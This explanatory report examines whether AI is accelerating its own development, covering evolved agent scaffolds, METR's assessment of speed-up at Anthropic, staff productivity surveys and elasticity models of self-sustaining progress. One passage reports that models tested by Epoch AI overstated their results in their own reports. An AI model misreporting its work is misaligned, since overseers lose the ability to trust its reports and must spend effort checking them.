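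Gains can also build up because each version inherits the last one's code. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) compared repairing the previous version of a robot-control program with writing a new one from scratch. Repair did better in 26 of 34 rounds. The new programs varied enormously, but occasionally one matched the best repaired version. Inheriting code made progress more reliable but did not raise the limit on how good the program could get.

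Wu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in their survey of the field. They find that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, improve how they make later ones, but that nobody has yet demonstrated self-improvement that reliably accelerates.

### The cost of checking

Even when self-improvement works, it may use more tokens (pieces of text) than it saves. *The RSI Tax* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026) measured this by giving agents a long series of tasks and counting all the tokens they read and wrote. The "tax" is the number of tokens used for improvement rather than for the tasks.

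One study compared three elaborate methods with a very simple one. The elaborate methods searched for better scaffolds or skills and tested the candidates on earlier tasks. In the simple method, the model reviewed its recent failures and updated a note of at most 2,048 tokens, which it read before later tasks. Across two models and two sets of tasks, the simple method matched or beat all three others and used 66% to 71% fewer tokens on average. It was 4.7 percentage points more accurate than an agent that learned nothing, and used 3.6% more tokens.

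Testing candidates took 75% to 94% of the resources the elaborate methods used for improvement. In one set of 89 tasks, a method called Meta-Harness used fewer tokens on the tasks themselves, 184 million compared with 214 million for the note. But it used another 578 million tokens to find those savings. At that rate, it would need about 1,700 tasks to break even, assuming it made no further changes and the savings lasted.

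A company that runs the same agent millions of times could easily recover that cost, so the result applies mainly to short series of tasks. The accuracy differences are also small. On those 89 tasks, the agent solved only one more with the note than with Meta-Harness, and the researchers tried only one order of tasks. The token counts are more convincing because the gaps are large. ELITE uses few tokens partly because it avoids testing candidates on tasks.

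### Do the gains vanish with the next model?

A sceptic can accept all these gains and still argue that they are temporary. A scaffold often makes up for a particular model's weaknesses, such as losing track of a long file, and the next model may not have them. Zhang and colleagues tested this by putting other models into scaffolds that the Darwin Gödel Machine had already produced:

| Benchmark | Model | Starting scaffold | Evolved scaffold |
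|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used in the run) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot | o3-mini (used in the run) | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

The Polyglot results support the sceptic. The evolved scaffold raised o3-mini's score by 16.5 points but the other two models' scores by only about one point. On SWE-bench, however, the newer Claude gained even more from the scaffold than the older Claude it was built for, and outperformed the older model only when using it.

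Changing only the model can also make a large difference. In *ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026), a newer model passed 46 of 203 data-processing tests, up from 2, with the same scaffold. In Ren and colleagues' experiments, the same starting scaffold scored 33.3% with a Qwen model and 60.0% with DeepSeek. That gap is about as large as the total gain ELITE then achieved with DeepSeek.

The best reply is that an agent can improve its scaffold again for each new model. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026) argue in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* that a fixed model must eventually reach a ceiling, but that new tools and new ways of dividing up a task can let it do more before then. A stronger model can start that process again from a higher level. ELITE's results with Claude Opus 5.5 support this, because even a model this strong, in a scaffold people had already refined, gained 11.7 points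 on SWE-bench Pro and 6 to 8 points on the other two benchmarks.

Stronger models may also be better at finding improvements. On SWE-bench Pro, ELITE added 25.6 points with DeepSeek and 12.3 with the weaker Qwen, and the two Gödel machines also gained more with DeepSeek. The threshold view predicts this pattern. But on Polyglot, which was not used to evolve the agents, Qwen gained more than DeepSeek, so part of DeepSeek's advantage may be specific to SWE-bench Pro.

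Improving the scaffold again for every model would preserve the gains but might not speed up progress. If a better scaffold is always worth six months of model development, a developer who repeats the search stays six months ahead but moves no faster. Progress would accelerate only if the lead grew from one model to the next, and measuring that would require running the same search, at the same cost, on several generations of models.

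## Has AI assistance begun to speed up AI development?

An AI company can also work as a self-improving system, since each model helps build the next. If that help matters much, the company's progress should have sped up by more than extra computing power can explain. On 5 November 2026, METR published the most thorough attempt yet to check this, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (R&D is research and development).

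### What METR measured at Anthropic

METR's staff spent 11 weeks on the assessment, from 12 August to 29 October. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes METR's list of what they could see, which included benchmark scores for unreleased models, past gains in algorithmic efficiency, training compute, headcount, staff surveys, and the amount Anthropic spent on running agents. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld data it considered too sensitive.

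The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. This judgement also draws on the interviews and on evidence METR can't publish. METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were 1.3x or 3x, and NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions some disagreement within the team.

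The ratio of 1.9 depends on the index's scale, since a point near the top may take less real improvement than a point lower down. The scores of Anthropic's models up to Claude Opus 4.6 rose in a fairly straight line, at about 13.6 points a year, which is somewhat reassuring.

In the spring of 2026, the case for a speed-up still rested mainly on one model. Anthropic calculated that Claude Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that line, or about five months ahead of schedule. But Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model released soon afterwards, was only 1.0 point above it. METR had more data, including scores for three unreleased models that finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Including new models raised the estimate to 1.9 from the 1.7 that Anthropic had published with its Haiku 5.5 model. As thezvi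 points out, this makes it much harder to explain the change as a single jump at Mythos.

### What else could have caused it?

METR is confident that the speed-up did not come from faster growth in training compute, an explanation outsiders could not rule out. Todd had warned in the spring, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, that one strong result on agent tasks might reflect an unusually large increase in training compute that the company couldn't sustain.

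Compute could still have driven much of Anthropic's progress. METR found only that compute growth did not speed up, so other factors must account for the entire increase in the rate of progress, and they must have sped up by more than 1.9 times. Suppose that the index rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, that Anthropic's training compute grows fivefold a year, and that its efficiency used to grow threefold a year. Efficiency then supplied 41% of the old rate of progress, and compute supplied 59%. For the total to reach 190% of the old rate with compute's contribution unchanged, efficiency's contribution has to rise from 41% to 131%, or 3.2 times as much. Efficiency would then be growing about 34-fold a year.

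That is hard to believe. At METR's lower figure of 1.3, the same calculation gives about sevenfold, which is much easier to accept. The index may also have risen partly because Anthropic got better at training models on the kinds of tasks found in benchmarks.

METR attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to the use of AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), but stresses that this number is very uncertain. If the total speed-up is 1.9-fold and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI. AI assistance would then be making progress about 1.6 times as fast, which is enough to pass the acceleration test. If the total speed-up were only 1.3-fold, with the same share due to AI, AI's effect would be about 1.2-fold.

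AI probably contributed less to the start of the speed-up than to its later stages. METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, and progress had already sped up once before, when reasoning models arrived. In April 2026, Epoch AI found that earlier speed-up on three of four measures of capability, but not on the fourth, which was based on a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. Developers had made several changes in the same few months, using more reinforcement learning and letting models compute for longer before answering. People devised those changes, so a doubling in the rate of progress is not by itself evidence of self-improvement.

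METR's comparison period may also have been unusually slow for Anthropic. The company released its first reasoning model in February 2025, five months after OpenAI, so it had none on sale for nearly a year of that period. If Anthropic's normal pace was 25% faster than the measured one, the speed-up falls from 1.9 to about 1.5.

### How much can outsiders check?

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish defended the decision, saying the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster.

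The redactions do not mean that Anthropic wrote the conclusions, some of which were unwelcome to it. An Associated Press story carried by KSL reports METR's finding that the company's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration. METR takes no payment for its work, though AI companies give it free access to their models. Readers still have to trust METR's judgement, especially on the 80% figure, to a degree that METR considers far from ideal. The assessment also covers only one company.

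A bigger problem is that most benchmarks consist of well-specified tasks that a program can score, and a model can improve at those faster than at ordinary work. In a March 2026 note, METR reported that open-source maintainers would have rejected roughly half of recent agents' code changes that had passed the SWE-bench tests.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that this gap is widening, based on data from OpenAI and Google about the length of real tasks that AI completes inside those companies. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than benchmark-based forecasts implied. Naam used little data from Anthropic because the company had not released any of the same quality. His evidence does not contradict METR's index, but it is a good reason not to assume that AI's usefulness in research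 also grew twice as fast.

### Counting code

Anthropic's own measures have grown far more than the index. In an October 2026 securities filing, the company reported that Claude wrote over 90% of its code contributions in September. Its engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024.

More code doesn't mean proportionally more research. According to an earlier Anthropic figure, contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa of METR found that, under standard economic models, this implies that coding agents alone more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers (Kwa, 2026). Others at METR disagree. The result assumes that each line is as useful and concise as the lines people wrote before 2025.

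A simple version of such a model shows how much depends on that assumption. Suppose that

research output = code^0.5 × other work^0.5

so that code and everything else (reading, planning, interpreting results) matter equally. Eight times as much code with the same amount of other work gives √8, or 2.8 times as much research. If half of the new code is padding, the answer falls to √4, or 2. Putting in 45 instead of 8 gives 6.7, which would mean that research output more than doubled between the second and third quarters. METR's estimate of overall progress leaves little room for a jump like that, so the likelier explanation is that the average line of code became less valuable. When an agent can write code for almost nothing, people ask for a lot of code that they would never have bothered to write themselves.

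Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. This is a more relevant measure than lines of code. But Anthropic's own models produced the ratings behind it, and a model that judges research poorly may also misjudge who led it. Anthropic was more cautious in *When AI builds itself*, writing that Claude could already match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but was still much weaker at choosing goals.

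### What the staff say

Anthropic's employees report much larger gains than METR found:

- In August 2025, the company surveyed 132 engineers, who could fully hand over up to 20% of their tasks, according to Shibu (2025), in *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI*.
- With Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, heavy users gave a median speed-up of 2 and a mean of over 3. Hjalmar Wijk of METR, whom wunan quotes on an online forum, suspected that the numbers were inflated.
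- In 2026 the reported gain rose to about 4 with Mythos Preview and about 6 with Mythos 5, and by October to 12 with the best internal model.

A literal fourfold increase in productivity would be enormous. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the safety research group Redwood Research, explains that in one sense this would mean Anthropic was indifferent between keeping its AI and giving it up for technical staff who did four hours' work in every hour, in meetings and thinking as well as in coding. Redwood thought that very unlikely.

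METR calls the reports of a 12-fold speed-up very weak evidence. Infobae explains that they came from informal polls on the company's chat system, which people answered with little effort, and that a gain for one employee may not carry over to the company. A researcher who does half the job 12 times as fast and the other half at the old speed finishes in 54% of the time, a speed-up of 1.8. A 12-fold speed-up on some tasks is therefore compatible with METR's estimate. Some of these tasks may also be ones that nobody would have done without AI.

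METR had objected to an Anthropic survey before. In February 2026, Anthropic cited the views of 16 staff in a report on the risks of its models. In its May review, METR (2026) concluded that the answers provided little information about the level of risk because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and poorly framed, and earlier METR research had shown that people estimate such things badly.

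### Developers who felt faster

That research was a trial METR ran in early 2025, described in Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast*. METR recruited 16 experienced developers from major open-source projects, who listed 246 real tasks of an hour or two each and estimated how long each would take. METR then decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. Randomizing by task matters a great deal with only 16 people, because it compares each developer with themselves instead of comparing keen AI users with everybody else.

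In one study, developers expected AI to make them 24% faster but took 19% longer when they could use it. Afterwards, they still believed it had made them 20% faster. Most of them had used the Cursor editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, on large projects they had worked on for years. Davison's *Does AI really make coding faster?* quotes Nate Rush, one of the researchers, as saying the study did not fully explain why the developers' beliefs differed from the measured results.

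These results are out of date as a measure of the tools, but they are still good evidence that people misjudge their own speed. The developers in the trial overestimated by a factor of about 1.4. That error is too small to explain the answers at Anthropic, since dividing 12 by 1.4 still leaves more than 8.

METR began a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025, but many developers refused to take part because they did not want to do any of their tasks without AI. Those who benefited most from AI were probably the most likely to refuse, so the data would understate its usefulness. In February 2026, METR (2026) called the results unreliable and said it would change the trial's design. It thought developers were probably getting more of a speed-up than a year earlier, but considered the data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase, as quoted in Birchtree's *An update from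 the study that said devs were actually slower*.

One way around the problem is to give everyone AI and vary which model they get. In November 2026 METR described a pilot of this kind, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*. Participants had eight hours of their own working time to make a training script run faster, and METR randomly assigned each one to Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. A trial like this can show how much more one generation of models helps than the last. That is more useful for judging self-improvement than a comparison with no AI, since hardly anyone at an AI company works without it now.

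### Can AI do the research on its own?

So far these measures mostly concern assisted research. METR's interviewees said that AI was speeding up research mainly by helping people. According to KSL, METR's understanding is that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". Three public studies from 2026 tested how far AI gets with less human direction, and their results look contradictory at first.

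Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, from October, reports the least favorable results. It tested whether models could invent a training method as good as one people had recently developed, giving each model thousands of dollars to spend on experiments. Two of the models had never seen the human method. Of these, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of its gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their reports. Two newer models did better but still did not fully match the human method, even though they already knew of it.

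A model may have been trained on thousands of papers about training methods, so a test whose answer is already published may measure recall instead of invention. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) avoided this problem by using two research questions whose answers had not yet been published. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both of the resulting papers. Two papers is a tiny sample, and human researchers often have papers rejected too, but the agents failed at something other than programming.

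*TasteVal*, by Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), gives almost the opposite impression. It tests models on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model being tested designs experiments and draws conclusions from them, while the same separate coding agent runs them every time, which separates judgement about experiments from programming skill. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts and set a demanding standard by comparing models with the best expert attempt on each task. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as those best attempts, so it could match an expert who needed 100 chip-hours using about 43. The efficiency of the leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

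These results can all be right because the studies tested different parts of research. In *TasteVal*, a person had already chosen the question, and the model had to find out as much as possible from a limited number of experiments. Epoch AI's task required a new idea as good as one that human specialists had found, and most specialists' ideas are not that good either. Kirgis and colleagues asked for a whole piece of work that experts would accept, so one serious weakness was enough to make it fail. The studies also used different models: Opus 5.5 is newer than GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, and a skill that doubles every three months can change a lot between July and October.

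A company can also move much faster without a model that passes the harder tests. Suppose people spend 30% of a project choosing the question, having the main idea and judging the result, all without help from AI. If AI makes the remaining 70% four times as fast, the project takes 0.3 + 0.7/4, or 47.5% of the original time, a speed-up of 2.1 times. By this arithmetic, METR's doubling and Epoch AI's 2% don't conflict.

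But even if AI makes that 70% instant, Amdahl's law limits the overall speed-up to a factor of 3.3. Any further gain has to come from the remaining 30%, where Epoch AI and Kirgis and colleagues found agents weakest. That 30% also includes checking, which the models' exaggerated reports slow down because somebody has to find out which claims are true.

OpenAI reports that in June 2026 the total running time of agents in its research organisation exceeded the total working time of its people for the first time. By mid-August, it says, the organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human labour. Like lines of code, this measures activity, so four agents that each spend two hours trying the same bad idea count as a full day of agent time.

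### Have discoveries sped up elsewhere?

If AI makes research faster in general, the number of discoveries should be rising outside the AI companies as well. In METR's *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?* (August 2026), Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush gathered every public data series they could find and looked for a change in slope around January 2026. AI agents collected and analysed the data. Cunningham and Rush checked the results but expected some mistakes to remain.

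The change was sharpest in computer security. Developers of cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, disclosed nine security flaws in 2025 and 36 in the first half of 2026. OpenSSL, which encrypts internet traffic, had six in 2025 and 39 by early August 2026, including 18 confirmed AI discoveries. The number of flaws that attackers are known to have used rose much less, so many of the extra discoveries may be minor, though attackers often take months to use a flaw.

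METR found that AI had probably sped up work in mathematics, though the effect was hard to measure. Its evidence included three problems from well-known lists that AI had helped to solve. That part of the note is already out of date, because two Millennium Prize problems that METR was tracking have since been solved. AI agents at OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September, and an AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis in November.

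METR found no clear speed-up in any of seven series in its third category, making algorithms more efficient, which is the closest to AI research. The chess program Stockfish has continued to gain about 50 Elo points a year from better software, as it has since 2013. In a contest to train a small image classifier as fast as possible, an AI system from the company Hiverge cut the record of 2.59 seconds by about 23%, but people had made improvements that large before. The NanoGPT speedrun has progressed steadily since September 2025, after a slow start to that year. Contestants could have used AI help that they did not mention.

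This puzzled METR, since researchers had published several impressive examples of AI finding better algorithms, including AlphaEvolve's. METR suggests that people may have spent much more money on using AI to look for security flaws. Optimisation may also be harder for language models. Companies may also be keeping their best discoveries to themselves, which would fit Anthropic's redactions. Anthropic also limits how much the public version of Fable 5 can help with building frontier language models, so outsiders may not get the same help as its staff.

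The lack of a speed-up in the public record is therefore only weak evidence against one inside Anthropic. It does count against the idea that a strong model automatically makes algorithms improve faster wherever people use it. Any gains Anthropic gets from AI probably depend on its staff, its chips and its large spending on running agents, as well as on the model.

### How dated forecasts have done

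AI companies have made several public forecasts about automating their own work. In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI would write all the code for software engineers within a year, according to Shibu. That month Anthropic also said it expected "powerful AI", intellectually matching or exceeding Nobel Prize winners in most fields, by late 2026 or early 2027. In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company aimed to have an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, but might completely fail to reach these goals.

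Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%. It also forecast that by then AI might make research engineering at leading companies about twice as fast, and would usually succeed at tasks that take a skilled engineer a full day.

| Forecast | Due | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI writes all code (Amodei) | March 2026 | Missed. Six months later Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code, while AI wrote about half of Google's new code in 2026 |
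| Automated research intern (OpenAI) | September 2026 | Probably met for assigned, well-specified work, but OpenAI set no pass mark |
| Research engineering twice as fast, and day-long tasks (Redwood Research) | Early 2027 | Probably met early |
| Powerful AI (Anthropic) | Early 2027 | Not yet due |
| Automated AI researcher (OpenAI) | March 2028 | Not yet due |

The intern is the hardest of these to score. OpenAI's agents now do a lot of work that a company might give to an intern. For example, OpenAI says in an account quoted by METR that GPT-5.6 Sol launched and monitored the training of a small helper model, which let the main model generate text over 15% more efficiently. An intern also needs somebody to set the task and check the result, so the failures in the studies by Epoch AI and by Kirgis and colleagues don't count heavily against the claim to have built an intern, though they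 would count against a claim to have built the researcher.

Sceptics' forecasts have also been wrong. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR's team did not expect to find a substantial acceleration. thezvi puts a doubling in the pace of progress several months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*, one of the most aggressive forecasts, while Naam's data on real tasks suggests that this schedule is too fast. Both can be true if AI helps researchers more than its ability to finish long tasks alone would suggest.

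The Indian Express reports only that OpenAI says it is "making strong progress" toward the 2028 goal. Repeating Epoch AI's experiment would be a reasonable way to test whether OpenAI has met it. Someone would have to pick a training method that people had just invented but not yet published, give OpenAI's system the same budget and no hints, and see whether it found something as good.

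## Could the speed-up continue without more computing power?

METR found that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up at Anthropic, but the company kept adding computing power throughout. The finding therefore does not show whether progress could keep speeding up if chips, staff and other outside inputs stopped growing, which is the test for self-sustaining acceleration. If it could, a company might go through several generations of models in the time it takes to build a data centre. Otherwise, the speed of self-improvement would depend in the long run on how fast people can supply chips, power and money.

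Cunningham and colleagues worked out how strong the feedback from AI to AI research would have to be for the speed-up to continue without more computing power. They roughly estimate that the feedback is still too weak but getting stronger.

### The condition

The condition is built from elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay the same. If 1% more fertiliser gives 0.5% more wheat, the elasticity is 0.5. As long as it stays at 0.5, quadrupling the fertiliser doubles the wheat (4^0.5 = 2).

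A fixed team of researchers with no help from AI might start with an algorithmic efficiency of 1 and add 0.5 in a year, which is 50% growth. Its later growth depends on how past improvements affect the ease of finding new ones, measured as the elasticity of new improvements to existing efficiency. If the elasticity is 0.5, then by the time efficiency reaches 4, the team adds twice as much each year as it did at first, or 1.0, which is only 25% growth. If the elasticity is 1.5, the team adds eight times as much, or 4.0 a year, which is 100% growth. An elasticity of 1 would keep growth at 50%. In industries from farming to semiconductors, the elasticity has been well below 1, so steady progress has taken more and more researchers.

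AI adds a second path, because better algorithms make models more capable and those models help with research. To get the strength of a path, one multiplies the elasticities along it, and to get the total, one adds the paths together. Progress speeds up by itself if

*d* + *e* × *p* × *q* > 1

Here *d* is the direct effect of existing efficiency on new improvements, *e* is the effect of research effort on new improvements, *p* is the effect of AI capability on research effort, and *q* is the effect of algorithmic efficiency on AI capability. Research effort combines researchers, chips for experiments and chips for running agents. If *d* is below 1, subtracting it from both sides and dividing by 1 − *d* gives

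[*e* / (1 − *d*)] × *p* × *q* > 1

The part in brackets is the return to research. The whole product works much like Yudkowsky's *k*, the number of further improvements that each improvement makes possible.

### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Past growth gives an estimate of the return to research. When efficiency has grown at a steady rate, extra effort must have just offset the growing difficulty of finding improvements. The return is then the logarithm of efficiency's yearly growth factor divided by the logarithm of effort's. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and effort have both tripled each year, so the return is 1.

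For *q*, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index. Doubling training compute has added about 4.5 points to a model's score, which corresponds to an elasticity of 6.5 on the scale they use. They assume doubling algorithmic efficiency adds as much.

They found almost no evidence about *p*, so they calculated how large it would have to be. Since 1 × *p* × 6.5 must exceed 1, *p* must exceed about 0.15, which means that one more point on the index has to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 had raised its research productivity by 15%.

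The actual gain has probably been smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 alongside Anthropic's first coding agent. Cunningham and colleagues assume that AI did not speed up engineers' work at that time but later made them four times as productive, the figure Anthropic's staff reported for Mythos Preview. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. That makes the product just under 0.6, so the loop would have to be nearly twice as strong to sustain itself. Naam thought it would have to be five to ten times as strong.

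Even 9% is probably too high. The survey covered a different model from the one whose score the estimate uses, and the staff probably overstated their gains. Researchers' productivity also rises more than the overall pace of research, which depends on computing power too. Kwa guesses that researchers would have to become about 3.5 times as productive to double the overall pace of research and development. At that rate, making researchers four times as productive would speed up research and development about 2.2-fold, or 5% per point.

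But an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. If the first eight points raised productivity 1.2-fold and the last eight raised it 3.3-fold, the average would be 9%, but the recent gain would be about 15% a point, which is at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising, because the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

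The threshold itself depends heavily on how fast algorithmic efficiency has grown. Using the range of estimates for mainstream progress, and keeping everything else in the calculation the same, gives:

| Yearly growth in efficiency | Return to research | Gain needed per index point | Strength of loop at 9% a point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (small models) | 0.37 | 42% | 0.2 |
| 2.5-fold (frontier pre-training) | 0.83 | 18% | 0.5 |
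| 3-fold (Cunningham and colleagues) | 1.00 | 15% | 0.6 |
| 10-fold (Ho's guess for all of development) | 2.10 | 7% | 1.2 |

If Ho's guess and the 9% figure are both right, the loop is already strong enough to sustain the speed-up without more computing power. With Kwa's correction, its strength falls to about 0.7, which is below the threshold. The conclusion that AI has not reached it is therefore reasonable but fragile. In a note published by METR (2026), Whitfill and Cunningham call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

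### The missing numbers

AI companies could answer part of this question by publishing more data. Outsiders don't have good figures for training compute since 2024, or for the share of technical advances that AI systems produce. They also don't know how companies divide their research spending between staff, experiments and running agents.

Spending on agents gives a second way to estimate *p*. Older studies of the trade-off between better models and more computation imply that one extra index point is worth about as much as running 15 to 30% more copies of the same model. To get the effect on all research effort, Cunningham and colleagues multiply that figure by the agents' share of research spending. For *p* to reach 0.15, agents would have to account for about half of all research spending if the figure is 30%, and all of it if the figure is 15%.

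The agents' share was probably small until recently, but it is growing quickly. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The studies behind the 15 to 30% estimate date from 2023 or earlier, so it is no more reliable than the estimate based on staff surveys.

### Do METR's findings change the estimate?

METR's assessment of Anthropic came out about seven weeks after the September version of the calculation. Anthropic staff reported a 12-fold gain with the best internal model in October, three times the figure for Mythos Preview in the spring. At the pace METR measured, Anthropic's index rises about 26 points a year, or 13 in six months. A threefold increase over 13 points is about 9% per point, the same as before. The new polls therefore do not change the estimate, even if taken at face value, and METR gives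 good reasons to doubt them.

The doubling in Anthropic's rate of progress might look like proof that the loop is now strong enough, but a weaker loop can also produce it. In this model, if chips and staff keep growing steadily and the loop's strength *k* is below 1, progress eventually settles at

1 / (1 − *k*) times the rate it would have without the loop

A loop with a strength of 0.6 would make progress 2.5 times as fast. METR's best guesses imply that AI assistance is making Anthropic's progress about 1.6 times as fast, which a strength of just under 0.4 would explain. But if a stronger loop had only recently started, the speed-up would also pass through 1.6 as it rose. Whether the speed-up levels off while inputs keep growing steadily would show which explanation is right.

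The speed-up could also be smaller than measured. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports an objection from the philosopher Toby Ord, who points out that Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for that jump, Ord finds that progress is only about 1.4 times as fast. The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the test scores were just the part of METR's evidence that Anthropic hadn't redacted, and not the main part. METR also saw no clear bottleneck in the next 12 months, though with little confidence. But a company that keeps adding chips is a poor test of what would happen if it stopped adding them.

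### A spurt that runs out

A loop can be strong enough for a while and then weaken. Cunningham and colleagues expect this if AI is much better at improving some algorithms than others. In their example, training a model involves two processes, and AI can speed up only the second. If the compute costs of the two add up, overall efficiency *A* depends on the efficiencies *A*₁ and *A*₂ like this:

1/*A* = 1/*A*₁ + 1/*A*₂

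Suppose both processes start with an efficiency of 1. Then 1/*A* is 2, and overall efficiency is 0.5. If AI makes the second process ten times as efficient, 1/*A* falls to 1.1 and overall efficiency rises to 0.91, 1.8 times its starting value. Even if AI made the second process infinitely efficient, overall efficiency would only double, to 1.

The loop dies out well before that limit, so someone who measured it only at the start would wrongly expect it to keep going. At the start, a 1% improvement in the second process raises overall efficiency by 0.5%. After the tenfold improvement, another 1% raises it by only 0.09%. A loop that began with a strength of 1.5 would fall to 1 once the second process had doubled in efficiency, and to less than 0.3 after the tenfold gain.

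There is also a limit to how fast some algorithms can get. If a kernel already uses a chip at 50% of its full speed, AI can at most double the kernel's speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect the biggest gains in work that takes few resources to check, such as running models more efficiently, and smaller gains in work that takes many, such as designing architectures. AlphaEvolve's faster kernel fits this pattern.

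METR's test of agents on the NanoGPT speedrun gives some direct evidence of a spurt. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their gains roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending, while people's gains declined much more slowly. Cunningham calls this apple-picking, since the agents soon take the fruit they can reach and then find very little. The lag view predicts this pattern. A newer model may find improvements that earlier ones could not, though, in which case a series of short spurts could add up to lasting progress.

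The same results are also relevant to a second loop, in which AI finds ways to run AI with less computing power. A company can then run more agents on the same chips, and those agents can look for ways to reduce computing needs further. OpenAI's helper model for GPT-5.6 Sol is a small example. This loop could make up for weakness in the main one, but only if the extra agents find something new.

### Can more researchers replace experiments?

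Even very capable AI researchers would need chips to test their ideas. Whether the speed-up could continue without more computing power depends on how far careful thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments.

In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) argue that progress could keep accelerating without additional chips. They think the historical record suggests that the feedback from fully automated research could outweigh the growing difficulty of finding improvements. They also see possible ways around two other obstacles, the months it takes to train a new model and the computing power that experiments require. For example, more efficient algorithms reduce the computing power needed for training and experiments, though a company that uses them to finish training sooner gives up some of the improvement in its model. A follow-up model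 by Davidson and Houlden also accounts for a limit on how efficient software can become and for diminishing returns when many AI researchers work at once.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure whether researchers can replace computing power. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, which describes how much more compute per researcher a company uses when compute becomes cheaper relative to wages. If the elasticity is above 1, the two are substitutes, and enough of one can make up for a shortage of the other. If it is below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of either eventually limits progress.

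The difference becomes enormous when AI supplies the researchers. Suppose that researchers and compute matter equally at first, and that the supply of researchers then grows while compute stays fixed. Research effort grows by these factors:

| Elasticity of substitution | With 10 times the researchers | With 100 times the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
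| 0 | 1 | 1 |

At 0.5, the arithmetic is the same as in the spurt example, so even an unlimited supply of AI researchers could at most double research effort.

Whitfill and Wu used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over that period, and the companies used far more of it per employee. Whitfill and Wu's first model treats all research compute alike and gives an elasticity of 2.58, which would make an explosion without extra chips plausible.

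Their second model counts experiments close to the size of the largest AI models, because an idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one. The largest models grew faster than chip prices fell, so experiments at that size became more expensive relative to wages. The companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, which suggests that researchers could not replace it. This model gives an elasticity of −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the lowest value the theory allows.

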